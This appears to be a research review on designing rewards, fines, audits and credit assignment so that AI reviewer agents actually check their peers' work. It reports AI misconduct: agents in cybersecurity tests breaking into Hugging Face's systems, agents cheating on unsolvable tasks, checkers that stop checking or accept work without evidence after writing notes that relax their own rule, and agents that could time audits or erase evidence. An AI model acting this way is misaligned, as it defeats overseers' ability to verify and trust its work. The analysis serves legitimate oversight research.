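A re-checker can save effort just as a reviewer can, so someone has to check the re-checker too. If each level re-checks 20% of the work of the level below, 1,000 reviews lead to 200 re-checks, then 40 checks of those, then 8. Even if the levels continued forever, all of them together would add only 250 checks. At 6 dollars each, that is 1.50 dollars per patch, including 1.20 for the first level.

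However, the required fines grow with each level of checking. After a careful review, only 2% of patches still have a fault, so a re-checker that approves everything is right 98% of the time. A re-check costs the re-checker 6 dollars, and its share of the benefit is 0.20 dollars. If the designer checks 20% of re-checks, the fine for a missed fault must exceed 5.80 / (0.20 × 2%) = 1,450 dollars, compared with 75 dollars for the original reviewer. With a reliable record of the work, a fine of 29 dollars would be enough. The designer can also add patches with planted errors to those the re-checker receives.

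The levels of checking have to end in something that needs no further check. This could be a person who bears the loss from missed faults, since a person can handle eight cases per 1,000 patches, or an outside event, such as a client reporting that a patch broke.

Conway and colleagues settle disputes between a submitter and a checker by rerunning a single step of the computation. The two sides compare the state of their programs at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where the disagreement arose, and so on until one step is left. A public program then runs that step to determine which side is right. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes 30 rounds. One honest checker is therefore enough to expose a false result, whatever the others claim. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being malicious, at least one is honest 99.9% of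 the time. This calculation assumes the checkers are independent, so it doesn't apply to ten copies of one model.

A code reviewer can do something similar by supplying an input that makes the patch fail, since anyone can run it and see. A dispute about maintainability has no such test and may have to go to a panel, whose judgment can depend on how it is paid. *EigenAI* (2026) uses lightweight random audits without fines for routine checking and sends formal disputes to a committee, which repeats the computation and needs a large majority, such as two thirds. If the operator loses, the committee shares in its forfeited deposit, so the members profit from a guilty verdict. This is less of a worry when they compare outputs byte by byte, as they do in EigenAI, than it would be in a dispute about taste. TAO pays its arbitrators a fixed fee whatever they decide, which removes that bias but gives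 them no financial reason to look closely.

A recent investigation shows how much the upper levels can cost. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, according to Hall and Thompson. That is about $300 per transcript, although the sum also covered the message board.

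Wijk and colleagues, the investigators at the top of the chain, could not check much of what reached them. They tried to verify findings by hand, but their agents had written well over a thousand pages, and short extracts were hard to interpret without context. They caught a number of errors late and expect others remain. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human could have read the material in the six days they had.

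Adding another AI opinion did not always help. Semafor describes an analysis agent that did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. If a re-checker shares the checker's bias, the designer may pay for a second opinion that repeats the first mistake and become more confident in it.

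### Fines larger than the reward

A marketplace can take no more from a checker's owner than the owner has at stake, but this limit doesn't apply to a developer that trains the checker. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and may face a random audit. They start from the economist Gary Becker's argument that a large enough penalty allows inspections to be rare. People's limited wealth and the need to compensate them for risk restrict the use of such penalties. The provider of an AI agent, however, writes the agent's training objective, so it can set penalties far larger than the loss of a task's reward.

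Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. The provider must be able to scale up the penalty, the agent must be unable to learn before it acts whether an audit is coming, and the evidence must survive. If an agent can spend resources to find out when an audit is coming, the audit rate has a minimum that heavier penalties do not lower. If the evidence is easy to erase, no penalty or audit rate deters every agent.

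Withholding the reward can be too weak on its own. Suppose a task has no legitimate solution, an accepted answer earns 10 dollars, and cheating has a 20% chance of detection. If detection costs only the 10 dollars, a cheating attempt is worth 8 dollars on average and stopping is worth nothing. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the condition for deterrence as

p × (V + L) ≥ V,

where p is the chance of detection, V the gain from acceptance and L the extra loss on detection, leaving aside any difference in the cost of preparing the two reports. In this case L has to be at least 40 dollars.

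The alternative is to pay the agent for stopping, which lowers what it gains by cheating. A credit of 4 dollars halves the necessary fine to 20 dollars, and a credit above 8 dollars makes the fine unnecessary. Gans and Holden argue that the lack of both a fine and a credit for stopping contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents earned credit only for a correct answer, and the disqualification they expected could take away no more than that credit.

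That model covers the audited agent, but a checker that may face a re-check is itself an audited agent. The condition about advance knowledge therefore applies to the checker too, and the designer should choose which reviews to re-check after the verdicts are in. The counterpart to credit for stopping is a small payment for returning a patch unread. Suppose the fee is 3 dollars and both fines in the table apply. A careful reviewer keeps 0.40 dollars per patch, and one that approves without reading keeps nothing. If the designer pays 0.20 dollars for the answer "I could not check this", a reviewer that can't do the work earns more by saying so than by approving the patch unread, while one that can do the work still earns more by reviewing carefully.

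Very large fines are harder to carry over to this setting, because a missed fault doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped anything. Raising the fine from 75 to 750 dollars at the same re-check rate would cost a careful reviewer an average of 3 dollars in fines per review, more than the review itself costs. With a 5-dollar fine for false alarms, the reviewer would also start flagging patches with only a 3% chance of a fault. Large fines are better suited to missing or falsified records, which careful reviewers rarely produce. Gans and Holden add that a nominal penalty doesn't necessarily change how an agent ranks its options. A fine that almost never occurs in training may fail to change that ranking.

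### Reputation

A designer can also penalise a checker later, by giving it less work. Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, describe a system that assigns tasks to AI agents partly by reputation, a score between 0 and 1. After each task, the system updates the score as follows:

new score = η × old score + (1 − η) × (performance − κ × failure rate − μ × recent anomaly rate).

Here η controls how much the past counts, κ controls the weight of long-term failures, and μ controls the weight of recent suspicious behaviour. DART permanently removes an agent whose average anomaly score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65.

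In a simulation with 19 honest agents and three saboteurs, DART took 2 rounds to remove the saboteur that corrupted all its work, 11 rounds to remove the one that corrupted 70%, and 20 rounds to remove the one that corrupted 60%. It removed no honest agents. In further simulations, a threshold of 0.35 cut the average delay to 7.3 rounds but had a false-removal rate of 13.2%. Thresholds of 0.55 or more avoided false removals, with delays of up to 15.7 rounds.

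The effect on ordinary work was less clear. Without saboteurs, the full system raised task success from 89.1% to 93.3%. Adding only reputation to assignment by skill raised it to just 90.4%, a smaller change than the typical variation between runs. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that knows the threshold could mix good and bad work to stay below it.

DART verified the result of every task, and its saboteurs failed most of the time. But a reviewer that approves everything unread is wrong about only 10% of patches, so it would almost never reach either threshold. The designer needs a much longer record to identify it. Dismissing any reviewer that misses six or more faults in 100 re-checks would remove about 94% of reviewers that read nothing and 1.5% of careful ones. At a 20% re-check rate, however, 100 re-checks take 500 reviews. A reviewer that reads nothing saves 600 dollars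 over that time, so dismissal has to cost it about 650 dollars to deter it.

*TRUST* (2025), a system in which people and programs vote on the reasoning of language models, combines reputation with fines. The lower a human voter's reputation, the higher the chance of being fined for a wrong vote. Suppose that chance ranges from 10% for a perfect reputation to 50% for the worst, and that the designer eventually learns whether each verdict was right. The careful reviewer in the running example would then lose about $0.22 per review instead of $0.30, because more of the fines would fall on reviewers with poor records.

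Delay weakens penalties even for people. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* cites the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky packages of loans before the 2008 crash. Penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the firms' survival, whereas the firms would have lost market share at once if they had refused the business.

For an AI checker, the loss of future work matters mainly to its owner, who may be able to register the same model under a new name. A newcomer in DART starts with a reputation of 0.50, which is better than a ruined one, so the registration deposit has to exceed the value of a fresh start. For the penalty to change the model's own behavior, training has to link the loss of work to patches the model approved without reading, possibly hundreds of reviews earlier.

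## Training a checker and an author together

When rewards are training signals, every update changes the agents, so a reward table that encourages checking today may stop doing so later. As training makes the author agents more careful, the reviewer finds fewer errors and earns a fixed bounty less often, which is the verifier's dilemma. Once the expected bounty no longer outweighs the effort of a review, training starts to discourage the reviewer from reading the work.

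A checker that has stopped checking may not start again when faults return. Training can only reinforce what a model still does occasionally, so a checker that never looks never earns the bounty that would teach it to look again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the reward table during training.

### Two agents and eight reward tables

In the coding experiment, an author agent receives a programming problem and either writes a program or declines to answer. A checker reads the problem and the program, then either declines or writes a single test that should pass on correct code and fail on this program. Reference tests that neither agent controls show whether the program is correct.

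The table gives the designer's value for each outcome and the agents' rewards under the default settings.

| Outcome | Designer's value | Author's reward | Checker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, checker declines | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Correct program passes the checker's test | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
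| Wrong program, checker declines | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong program passes the checker's test | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Author declines | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

A wrong program that nobody catches is a silent failure, the worst outcome for the designer. The checker also loses 2.0 if its output is not a usable test.

Seven other reward tables each change a few of these numbers. Two give the author a larger reward for declining (0.20 or 0.55), one increases the penalties for its errors, and one reduces them. Another encourages the checker to speak up by raising the reward for a catch to 1.7 and lowering the penalty for a false alarm to 0.55. A sixth does the opposite, with a reward of 0.75 for a catch and a penalty of 1.7 for a false alarm. The last one penalises both agents for silent failures.

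Training then repeats the following round 80 times.

1. A program called the controller picks one of the eight tables.
2. The author trains for 75 steps while the checker stays fixed. For each problem it writes eight answers, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.
3. The checker trains for 75 steps in the same way, on fresh programs from the author, which now stays fixed. Problems that the author declined give the checker nothing to train on.
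4. Both agents work on held-out problems without training. The controller averages the designer's values over the outcomes and records the result as a score for the table it used.

The controller is a discounted Thompson sampler, a standard method for choosing among options whose rewards are uncertain and may change. For each table, it keeps a running total S of scores and a count N of uses, and multiplies both by 0.9 every round so that older results count less. To choose a table, it draws a random number for each one from a normal distribution with mean S/N and variance σ²/(N + 1), and picks the table with the highest draw. A table that the controller has not used for a while has a small N and therefore a wide distribution, so the controller soon tries it again.

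The controller has to adjust more slowly than the agents learn. If it switched tables every few steps, the agents would still be behaving as they had learned to under the previous table, and the results would be wrongly attributed to the new one. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with three schedules that used about the same total training. Forty rounds of 150 steps per agent gave the best final result and 160 rounds of 38 steps gave the worst, but they ran each schedule only once.

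### How the default table lost its checker

With the default table fixed throughout, the checker stopped checking. Partway through training, at round 46, it declined 99.7% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the checker had too little reason to inspect programs once correct ones became common, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. The author may well have improved on its training problems, but about 60% of its answers to held-out problems were still wrong at the end. Errors were still common, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

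The rewards may be another cause. When the program is correct, declining earns the checker 0.05, and any test earns it zero or less. When the program is wrong but none of the checker's eight attempts exposes the error, declining earns 0 and testing earns −0.15. Testing therefore earns more than declining only if at least one attempt exposes an error, which a small model may seldom manage. In all eight reward tables, a failed attempt on a faulty program earns no more than declining.

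Once the checker declines 99.7% of the time, only about one in 40 groups of eight attempts contains a test, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. The author's incentives then weaken too. Without a checker, a wrong answer earns 0.1, the same as declining, so the author loses nothing by guessing.

For the six coding agents, a designer could reverse the order of the penalties and penalize a reviewer more for staying silent on a faulty patch than for writing a test that missed the fault. The reviewer might respond with trivial tests, so the designer would still need a way to check their quality, such as planting errors.

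### What changing the rewards achieved

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, for both roles. The 200 held-out problems came from the same three collections as the training problems. The models also attempted 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent contest problems. The table shows wrong attempted answers as a share of all answers.

| Training | Held-out problems | LiveCodeBench |
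|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.8525 |
| Changing reward tables | 0.286 | 0.5675 |
| Fixed binary rewards | 0.608 | 0.8400 |
| Fixed default rewards | 0.598 | – |
| Author trained alone | 0.622 | – |

Under the binary rewards, the author gets 1 for a correct program, and the checker gets 1 for catching an error or for not flagging correct work. There are no penalties. The checker stayed active under this scheme, but the author had no incentive to decline a problem it couldn't solve.

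The trained author gave fewer wrong answers mostly because it declined more often, not because it wrote better code. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every problem, it failed on 58% of the held-out problems and 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems, close to the untrained model's rates. But it had learned which problems to avoid. On the problems it would normally have declined, its forced answers failed 86% of the time in the held-out set and 99% of the time in LiveCodeBench.

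That skill is useful, but it is weaker evidence about checking. When the researchers paired authors and checkers from different stages of training, the two untrained agents scored −0.05 on the designer's values. The final author scored 0.18 with the untrained checker and 0.21 with the final one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A designer could have replaced the trained checker with the untrained one at the end and kept most of the benefit.

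The checker may still have mattered during training, because the author was penalised when the checker caught its errors. The comparisons don't settle this, because no run trained the author alone with a penalty for wrong answers, though the reference tests could easily have supplied that penalty. In one solo run, the author earned nothing for declining. In another, it earned 0.1 for declining and ended up declining 97.5% of the held-out problems.

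That second run also shows why rewards in training don't behave like prices. A model that solves more than a tenth of the problems would earn more by attempting them all than by taking 0.1 for declining each one. The run probably collapsed anyway because training compares answers within a group and rescales the differences. When every attempt at a problem fails, an answer that declines scores well above the others, however small its reward.

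### Did the controller learn anything?

The controller used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, close to simple rotation. At the end, its estimates of the tables' values differed by less than 0.02, while the random draws it used to choose among them had a typical spread of 0.3 to 0.6. The measured values therefore had little effect on its choices.

A likely reason is that the agents keep their weights from round to round. A score after one round also reflects all the earlier rounds, so one table's contribution is hard to isolate. In the coding experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compare the controller with fixed tables and with training the author alone, but not with a plain rotation. The result is therefore stronger evidence for varying the rewards than for the controller's way of choosing them. Rotation would be easier to try, since it needs no evaluation between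 rounds.

Each main result comes from one training run. The reported confidence intervals account for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs. The drop from 0.619 to 0.286 is much too large to be explained by the choice of problems, and two related runs, one with a smaller checker and one with longer rounds, also ended with positive value for the designer. So the direction of the effect is believable, but its size could change a good deal with another seed.

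On LiveCodeBench, training led to far fewer wrong answers but lowered the total value to the designer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to more declined problems and to values that suited the training problems better than these harder ones. The value table also contributes, because a caught error is worth 0.5 and a declined problem only 0.1. If the checker catches more than 73% of errors, the designer's score is higher when the author submits a wrong answer than when it declines. The researchers present the values mainly as a ranking, but their sizes also matter because the controller averages them.

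### When there are no reference tests

The experiment depended on reference tests for every problem. A designer who has such tests can grade the author directly, so a trained checker is most valuable on later work without them. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) points out that a program either passes or fails its hidden tests, but code review has no comparable verifier.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a version for such work but do not test it. A judge, which could be a person or a debate between models, re-checks every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The designer picks that share after the verdicts are in.

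Flagged answers are overrepresented among the re-checked ones, so the designer has to correct for this before scoring a reward table. Suppose reviewers flag 100 of 1,000 patches, and the designer re-checks all 100 and a fifth of the other 900. If 4 of those 180 approved patches are faulty, each counts five times, for an estimated 20 silent failures. By chance, the sample could easily have contained 2 or 6 faulty patches, which would have given an estimate of 10 or 30. A controller that already has trouble distinguishing between reward tables would need much larger batches.

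The judge can also change if it is a model in training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this as an open problem. A checker from the same model family as the author can drift with the author until its verdicts no longer carry information. The survey found only one remedy, mixing model families, and calls it brittle. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic instead attacks the author's solution and the author replies before an AI judge decides.

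### Other ways to train a checker

Several other projects keep the reward rule fixed but choose a signal that holds up better as the author improves. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one model to write code and another to write tests that break it. They use separate models because a single model in both roles can reward itself with easy tests. The tester's reward is half for valid tests and half for difficult ones, where difficulty is

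½ × (pass rate on old tests − pass rate on new tests + 1).

The old tests are ones that earlier programs failed. If the author passes 95% of them and 90% of the new tests, the tester scores 0.525 for difficulty, the same as when a weaker author passed 50% and 45%. In theory, the tester's reward for writing tests slightly harder than the old ones doesn't fall as the author improves.

This adjustment may do little for the tester. Training compares test sets written for the same program, which all share the same pass rate on old tests, so the pass rate cancels out. Removing the store of old tests barely changed the tester's overall score (7.14 to 6.99 for the smallest model), though it did make the author worse. Removing the reward for validity lowered the tester's score much more, to 3.94.

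The trained authors scored slightly higher than authors trained on human-written tests, by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 points across three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues check every new test against a known correct solution, so their method also needs correct solutions during training.

*ExecCritic* (2026) deals with rare errors through its choice of examples. It rewards a test-writer for how well its test separates correct patches from wrong ones in a labelled set, measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and wrong patches. A checker that approves everything therefore scores 50% whether one patch in ten is wrong or one in a thousand. However, the reward also discourages careful checking, because an attempt loses half its reward if it takes over eight more turns than the shortest attempt at the same reward level.

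A model could also learn to make the errors that a checker practises on. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains one model both to insert bugs and to repair them, and finds that the bugs become unrealistic when unit tests alone determine the reward. To counter this, it ties the bugs to reference examples. A designer who trains a model to plant errors should expect those errors to become unrealistic in the same way.

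Written work has no unit tests, so it is harder to choose a training signal. *RLAC* (2025) has a critic name one requirement that the work probably violates, and an outside validator checks only that requirement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares rewarding a critic for the quality of its comments, for the improvement in the revised text, and for both jointly. The first reward can favor comments that look specific and useful but don't help, and the second can credit the critic for improvements the author made while ignoring it. The joint score is meant to credit the critic only when the author used its advice and the text got better.

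### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ties the reviewer's reward to whether it received the evidence it needed. Two agents work on separate tasks and then review each other's work, over ten episodes, with a memory of earlier ones. Each must accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log of it. But messages can carry only about 1,000 characters in total, and the logs usually run to 3,000 or more, so the agents should always reject.

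After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right. Since the work is correct 87% of the time, an agent that follows the rule against accepting work without the log learns that it was wrong in most episodes. Before training, both agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 65.0% of episodes, often after writing themselves a note relaxing the rule.

A fine for accepting bad work has the same weakness as the fines for missed faults, because it must grow as the work improves. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. Accepting blindly still pays unless

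λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of work that is correct. The fine must exceed about 11 at 87%, 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%.

Luo and colleagues instead score a verdict made without the log as 0 if it rejects and −1 if it accepts, regardless of which verdict is correct. A verdict made with the log scores 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the log. Each message and private note also receives a reward based on the verdicts it affects, and the agent's own task work receives a separate reward if it is correct.

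They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, and tested it on ten new task sequences at the full ten episodes.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The trained reviewer also accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of verdicts when paired with an untrained partner. The separate reward for task work seems to help. After four updates, a version without it solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method, and had three times the full method's rate of joint unsupported acceptance.

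The improvement is much smaller when the log can be sent and the reviewer has to judge it. The reported percentages imply that trained reviewers in that setting accepted 15 of 28 wrong pieces of work, compared with 18 of 26 before training. The reward explains this, because a reviewer who receives the log but accepts the work without reading it earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, while perfect judgement earns 1. If 99% of the work were correct, the gap would shrink to 0.02. The method makes reviewers insist on evidence, but it still rewards them less for examining that evidence as authors improve.

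Luo and colleagues note that the rule must be checkable by something outside the agents' control, such as signed tool outputs, and that the method doesn't cover evidence requiring judgement. For the six coding agents, it could enforce "approve only after the tests have run" but not "approve only if the tests are good". Planted errors would still be useful for the second rule. The results also come from one environment with pairs of agents, and the intervals reflect variation in the choice of sequences, not variation across repeated training runs.

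### Several checkers at once

Agarwal and colleagues outline, but do not test, an extension that triggers an expensive re-check when at least k checkers flag the same work. They expect free-riding, duplicate flags, and runs of false alarms as checkers influence one another.

Free-riding can make two reviewers worse than one. Suppose two reviewers receive the same patch and split a $20 bounty if both find the fault. A reviewer gains $0.40 by reading if its partner doesn't read, but loses $0.88 if its partner does, because it often has to share the bounty and seldom finds anything the partner missed. Two copies of one model can't easily agree that one of them will read. If they behave alike, each reads about 31% of patches at equilibrium, and together they catch 44% of faults. A single reviewer with the same bounty would read every patch and catch 80% of faults.

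Paying both reviewers in full for the same fault solves this once the bounty exceeds 23 dollars. But two thirds of the faults they find will then be duplicates, and the designer will pay twice for each.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest rewarding informative complaints (flags that contribute to a correct verdict) and penalising unnecessary ones, though they acknowledge that deciding which are informative may be hard. The strictest version pays a reviewer only for faults its partner missed, which is close to leave-one-out credit. With two equally good reviewers, each finds such a fault in only 1.6% of patches, so the bounty would have to exceed 115 dollars. Such a bounty is a poor way to pay for a second general review, but it gives a reviewer good reason to look where its partner doesn't, for example at security.

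If two reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of sound patches, independently of each other, requiring two flags for a re-check (k = 2) instead of one cuts unnecessary re-checks from nearly 10% of sound patches to 0.25%. It also cuts the share of faults caught from 96% to 64%, and it can weaken the incentive to read. A reviewer whose partner never reads can't trigger a re-check, so it gains nothing by reading, and both may end up not reading. With k = 1, a careful reviewer can trigger a re-check alone, and the designer can limit copying by collecting all the verdicts before showing any of them.

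## Dividing a group reward so that checking counts

In many multi-agent systems, AI agents earn a reward only for their joint result. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to that result, so that the designer can reward each one accordingly. For a checker, this means estimating what the result would have been without the check.

In the running example, a patch from one author agent alone is worth 4 dollars on average, and a patch from the author and one checker together is worth 8.80. The checker alone produces nothing, because it has no patch to review. Below, v(S) is the value that a set of agents S produces, N is the whole group, and n is its size. A designer could use any of three rules to divide the reward.

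- Equal shares give every agent v(N)/n.
- Leave-one-out credit gives agent i the difference v(N) − v(N without i).
- The Shapley value imagines the agents joining one at a time, in every possible order, and gives agent i the average of what it adds when it joins. As a formula, this is the sum, over all sets S that don't include i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Two agents can join in only two orders. The checker adds nothing if it joins first and 4.80 dollars if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.40 dollars, and the author's is 6.40 dollars.

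| Rule | Gain from checking, 10% of patches faulty | Gain from checking, 1% faulty | Fault rate above which a 2-dollar check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, six agents | $0.80 | $0.08 | 25% |
| Equal shares, two agents | $2.40 | $0.24 | about 8% |
| Shapley value | $2.40 | $0.24 | about 8% |
| Leave-one-out credit | $4.80 | $0.48 | about 4% |

With two agents, equal sharing and the Shapley value give the checker the same incentive to check, but an idle checker gets 2 dollars under equal sharing and nothing under the Shapley value. The checker's Shapley share also doesn't shrink when four bystanders join the group, because they add nothing to this patch.

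Of these rules, only leave-one-out credit makes checking profitable for the checker exactly when it benefits the group. At a 1% fault rate, the review isn't worth its cost to the group, and the checker loses money under every rule. But the two leave-one-out credits total $13.60 and the patch earns $8.80, so a designer paying in money would have to find the other $4.80 elsewhere.

The Shapley value halves the checker's credit because it includes an order in which the checker arrives before there is a patch. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that game theorists have long adapted the Shapley value to groups with restricted cooperation. If the designer counts only the order that can occur, the checker gets 4.80 and the author gets 4.00, for a total of 8.80. But the author's reward then doesn't take the checker's work into account.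 An author that halved its faults would earn 3 dollars more per patch, although the group would gain only 0.60.

### Copying a reward instead of dividing it

A training signal is a number, so the designer can give every agent the full amount. In most papers on training, "shared reward" means this arrangement. If the checker and the author each receive the full value of the patch, a check raises the checker's reward by 4.80 dollars, the same as under leave-one-out credit. This removes the dilution that makes reviewers idle in a group of six.

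Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. Subtracting the result the group would get without an agent from that agent's reward can reduce noise, and it leaves the average direction of training unchanged as long as the subtracted figure doesn't depend on what the agent did in that run.

A shared reward can be very noisy. Suppose all six coding agents receive the total value of six patches, and one reviewer sometimes skips its review. Chance variation in the other patches hides most of the review's effect. The $4.80 difference between rounds with and without the review reaches twice its standard error only after about 190 rounds of each kind. With leave-one-out credit on the reviewed patch, about 46 reviews are enough. If the total covered 60 patches, the shared reward would need about 1,500 rounds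 of each kind, while leave-one-out credit would still need 46 reviews. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance from a shared reward grows in proportion to the size of the team.

This partly explains why some researchers don't assign individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective signal and lets the agents learn their roles. It also points out that earlier agents, which shared weights and were trained only on a team reward, did as well as credit-assignment methods on a set of StarCraft tasks. With enough data and a small team, a designer may not need to divide the reward.

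### How an agent becomes idle

Copying the reward doesn't prevent idleness when a teammate can do the work alone. If the group succeeds as often with an idle agent as with a busy one, the shared reward gives the agent no reason to work, and even a small advantage from idling can lead it to idle. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where a reasoning agent grew lazy beside a planning agent, part of that advantage came from the training formula.

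To measure idleness, they blocked the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one step. They then compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. A small difference means the step had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew.

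Because the formula divides by the number of turns, training reinforces each turn of a successful two-turn run twice as strongly as each turn of a four-turn run with the same reward. Runs with idle agents had fewer turns early in training, so they benefited. Zhang and colleagues say that short runs also have an advantage when they fail, but their formula implies the opposite, since it also discourages each turn of a failed two-turn run twice as strongly. The bias towards short runs must therefore come from successful runs.

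To fix this, they removed the division and added a reward for influence, based on how much the probability of the next step changes when the model can't see the current one. They averaged this influence over similar steps in other runs to avoid generating new ones. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier output and start again, and rewarded a restart if hiding the old output made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

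| Average score on seven maths benchmarks | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, shared reward | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, with the remedy | 58.4 | 62.5 |

On the four benchmarks used to test removing one part at a time, the 7B model's average fell from 50.0 to 43.6 without the influence reward, to 45.0 with the division restored, and to 47.2 without restarts. The advantage over the shared reward may come partly from stability, because the reward in the shared-reward run collapsed to zero after about 150 steps.

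A checker's influence on other agents is a poor measure of how carefully it checks. An approval has the same effect on the next agent whether or not the checker read the patch, and a false alarm has a large effect. Rewarding influence would discourage blank reviews but could also encourage false alarms.

### What it costs to ask "what if?"

For six agents, leave-one-out credit needs seven results, one from the full group and one with each agent removed. The exact Shapley value needs a result for every nonempty subset of agents, which is 63 for six agents and more than a million for twenty. If each result requires running the agents again, the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the group grows.

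*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates the Shapley value exactly for small groups and estimates it for larger ones by sampling random joining orders. It first subtracts each agent's running cost, which would lower the checker's credit from 2.40 dollars to 0.40. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent at a time in a finished run. It presents the result as an approximation of the Shapley value, but the method is a leave-one-out comparison, which would credit the checker with 4.80 dollars in the running example.

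Measuring a checker's contribution takes unusually little computation when the check is a final review. The author's patch already exists, so the designer only has to work out what would have happened if the group had submitted it unchanged. But the client never receives that version, so the designer needs another way to find out whether it would have failed. If the checker works in the middle of a chain, the designer also has to rerun every later agent.

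To avoid extra evaluations, Deshmukh and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the team's reward from what each agent did. They then use it to score imaginary continuations generated by the later agents. In training, this reduced regret (the reward lost compared with the best possible) by 61% on Python coding relative to a shared reward, and by 17% on science questions relative to the best comparable method.

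The basic regression assumes that the agents' contributions simply add up. A check breaks that assumption, because its value depends on whether the patch has a fault. Deshmukh and colleagues extend the regression with terms for pairs of agents. Neither version can credit reading unless the data include more than the verdict.

### Counterfactual credit in training

Li and colleagues tested leave-one-out credit on pairs of agents solving maths problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers each problem without the Thinker's text, and the Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of the Solver's solo answer. The Solver's credit can't be calculated this way, because without the Solver there is no answer. Its reward instead mixes the joint and solo scores, giving more weight to the joint score when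 the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

They trained on 7,500 problems and compared the results with those from a version in which both agents received the joint score. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | Shared reward | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% |

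Across this and four other benchmarks, leave-one-out credit did better in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5. With a different training algorithm, it did better in 7 of 15, worse in 5 and equally well in 3. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the differences on MATH500 are small enough that any one of them could be due to chance. Leave-one-out credit also used more computation because it had to score the solo answers. Li and colleagues present the results as evidence that individual credit is useful, but don't claim that it is always better.

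Removing the Thinker after training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. Its net effect on results was therefore small, and so was the average credit available to it. A reviewer that checks mostly sound patches likewise changes few results and has little credit available on average.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and includes only four main methods designed for several agents. One, MAPPA, avoids counterfactuals by having an AI evaluator score every action. Another, Dr. MAS, rescales each agent's learning signal using that agent's own rewards, so that a specialist with unusually large or small rewards doesn't destabilise training.

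Another method, C3, replaces one message or agent and compares the results, but accounts of it differ. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, it reruns the later agents and evaluates each new result, whereas according to Zhang's survey, a language model usually predicts what the new result would have been. Rerunning the agents takes a lot of computation, while a comparison based on a prediction is only as accurate as that prediction. Evidence for the field is thin, as only 10 of the 42 papers that the survey examined in full reported repeated training runs.

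### Credit for checkers

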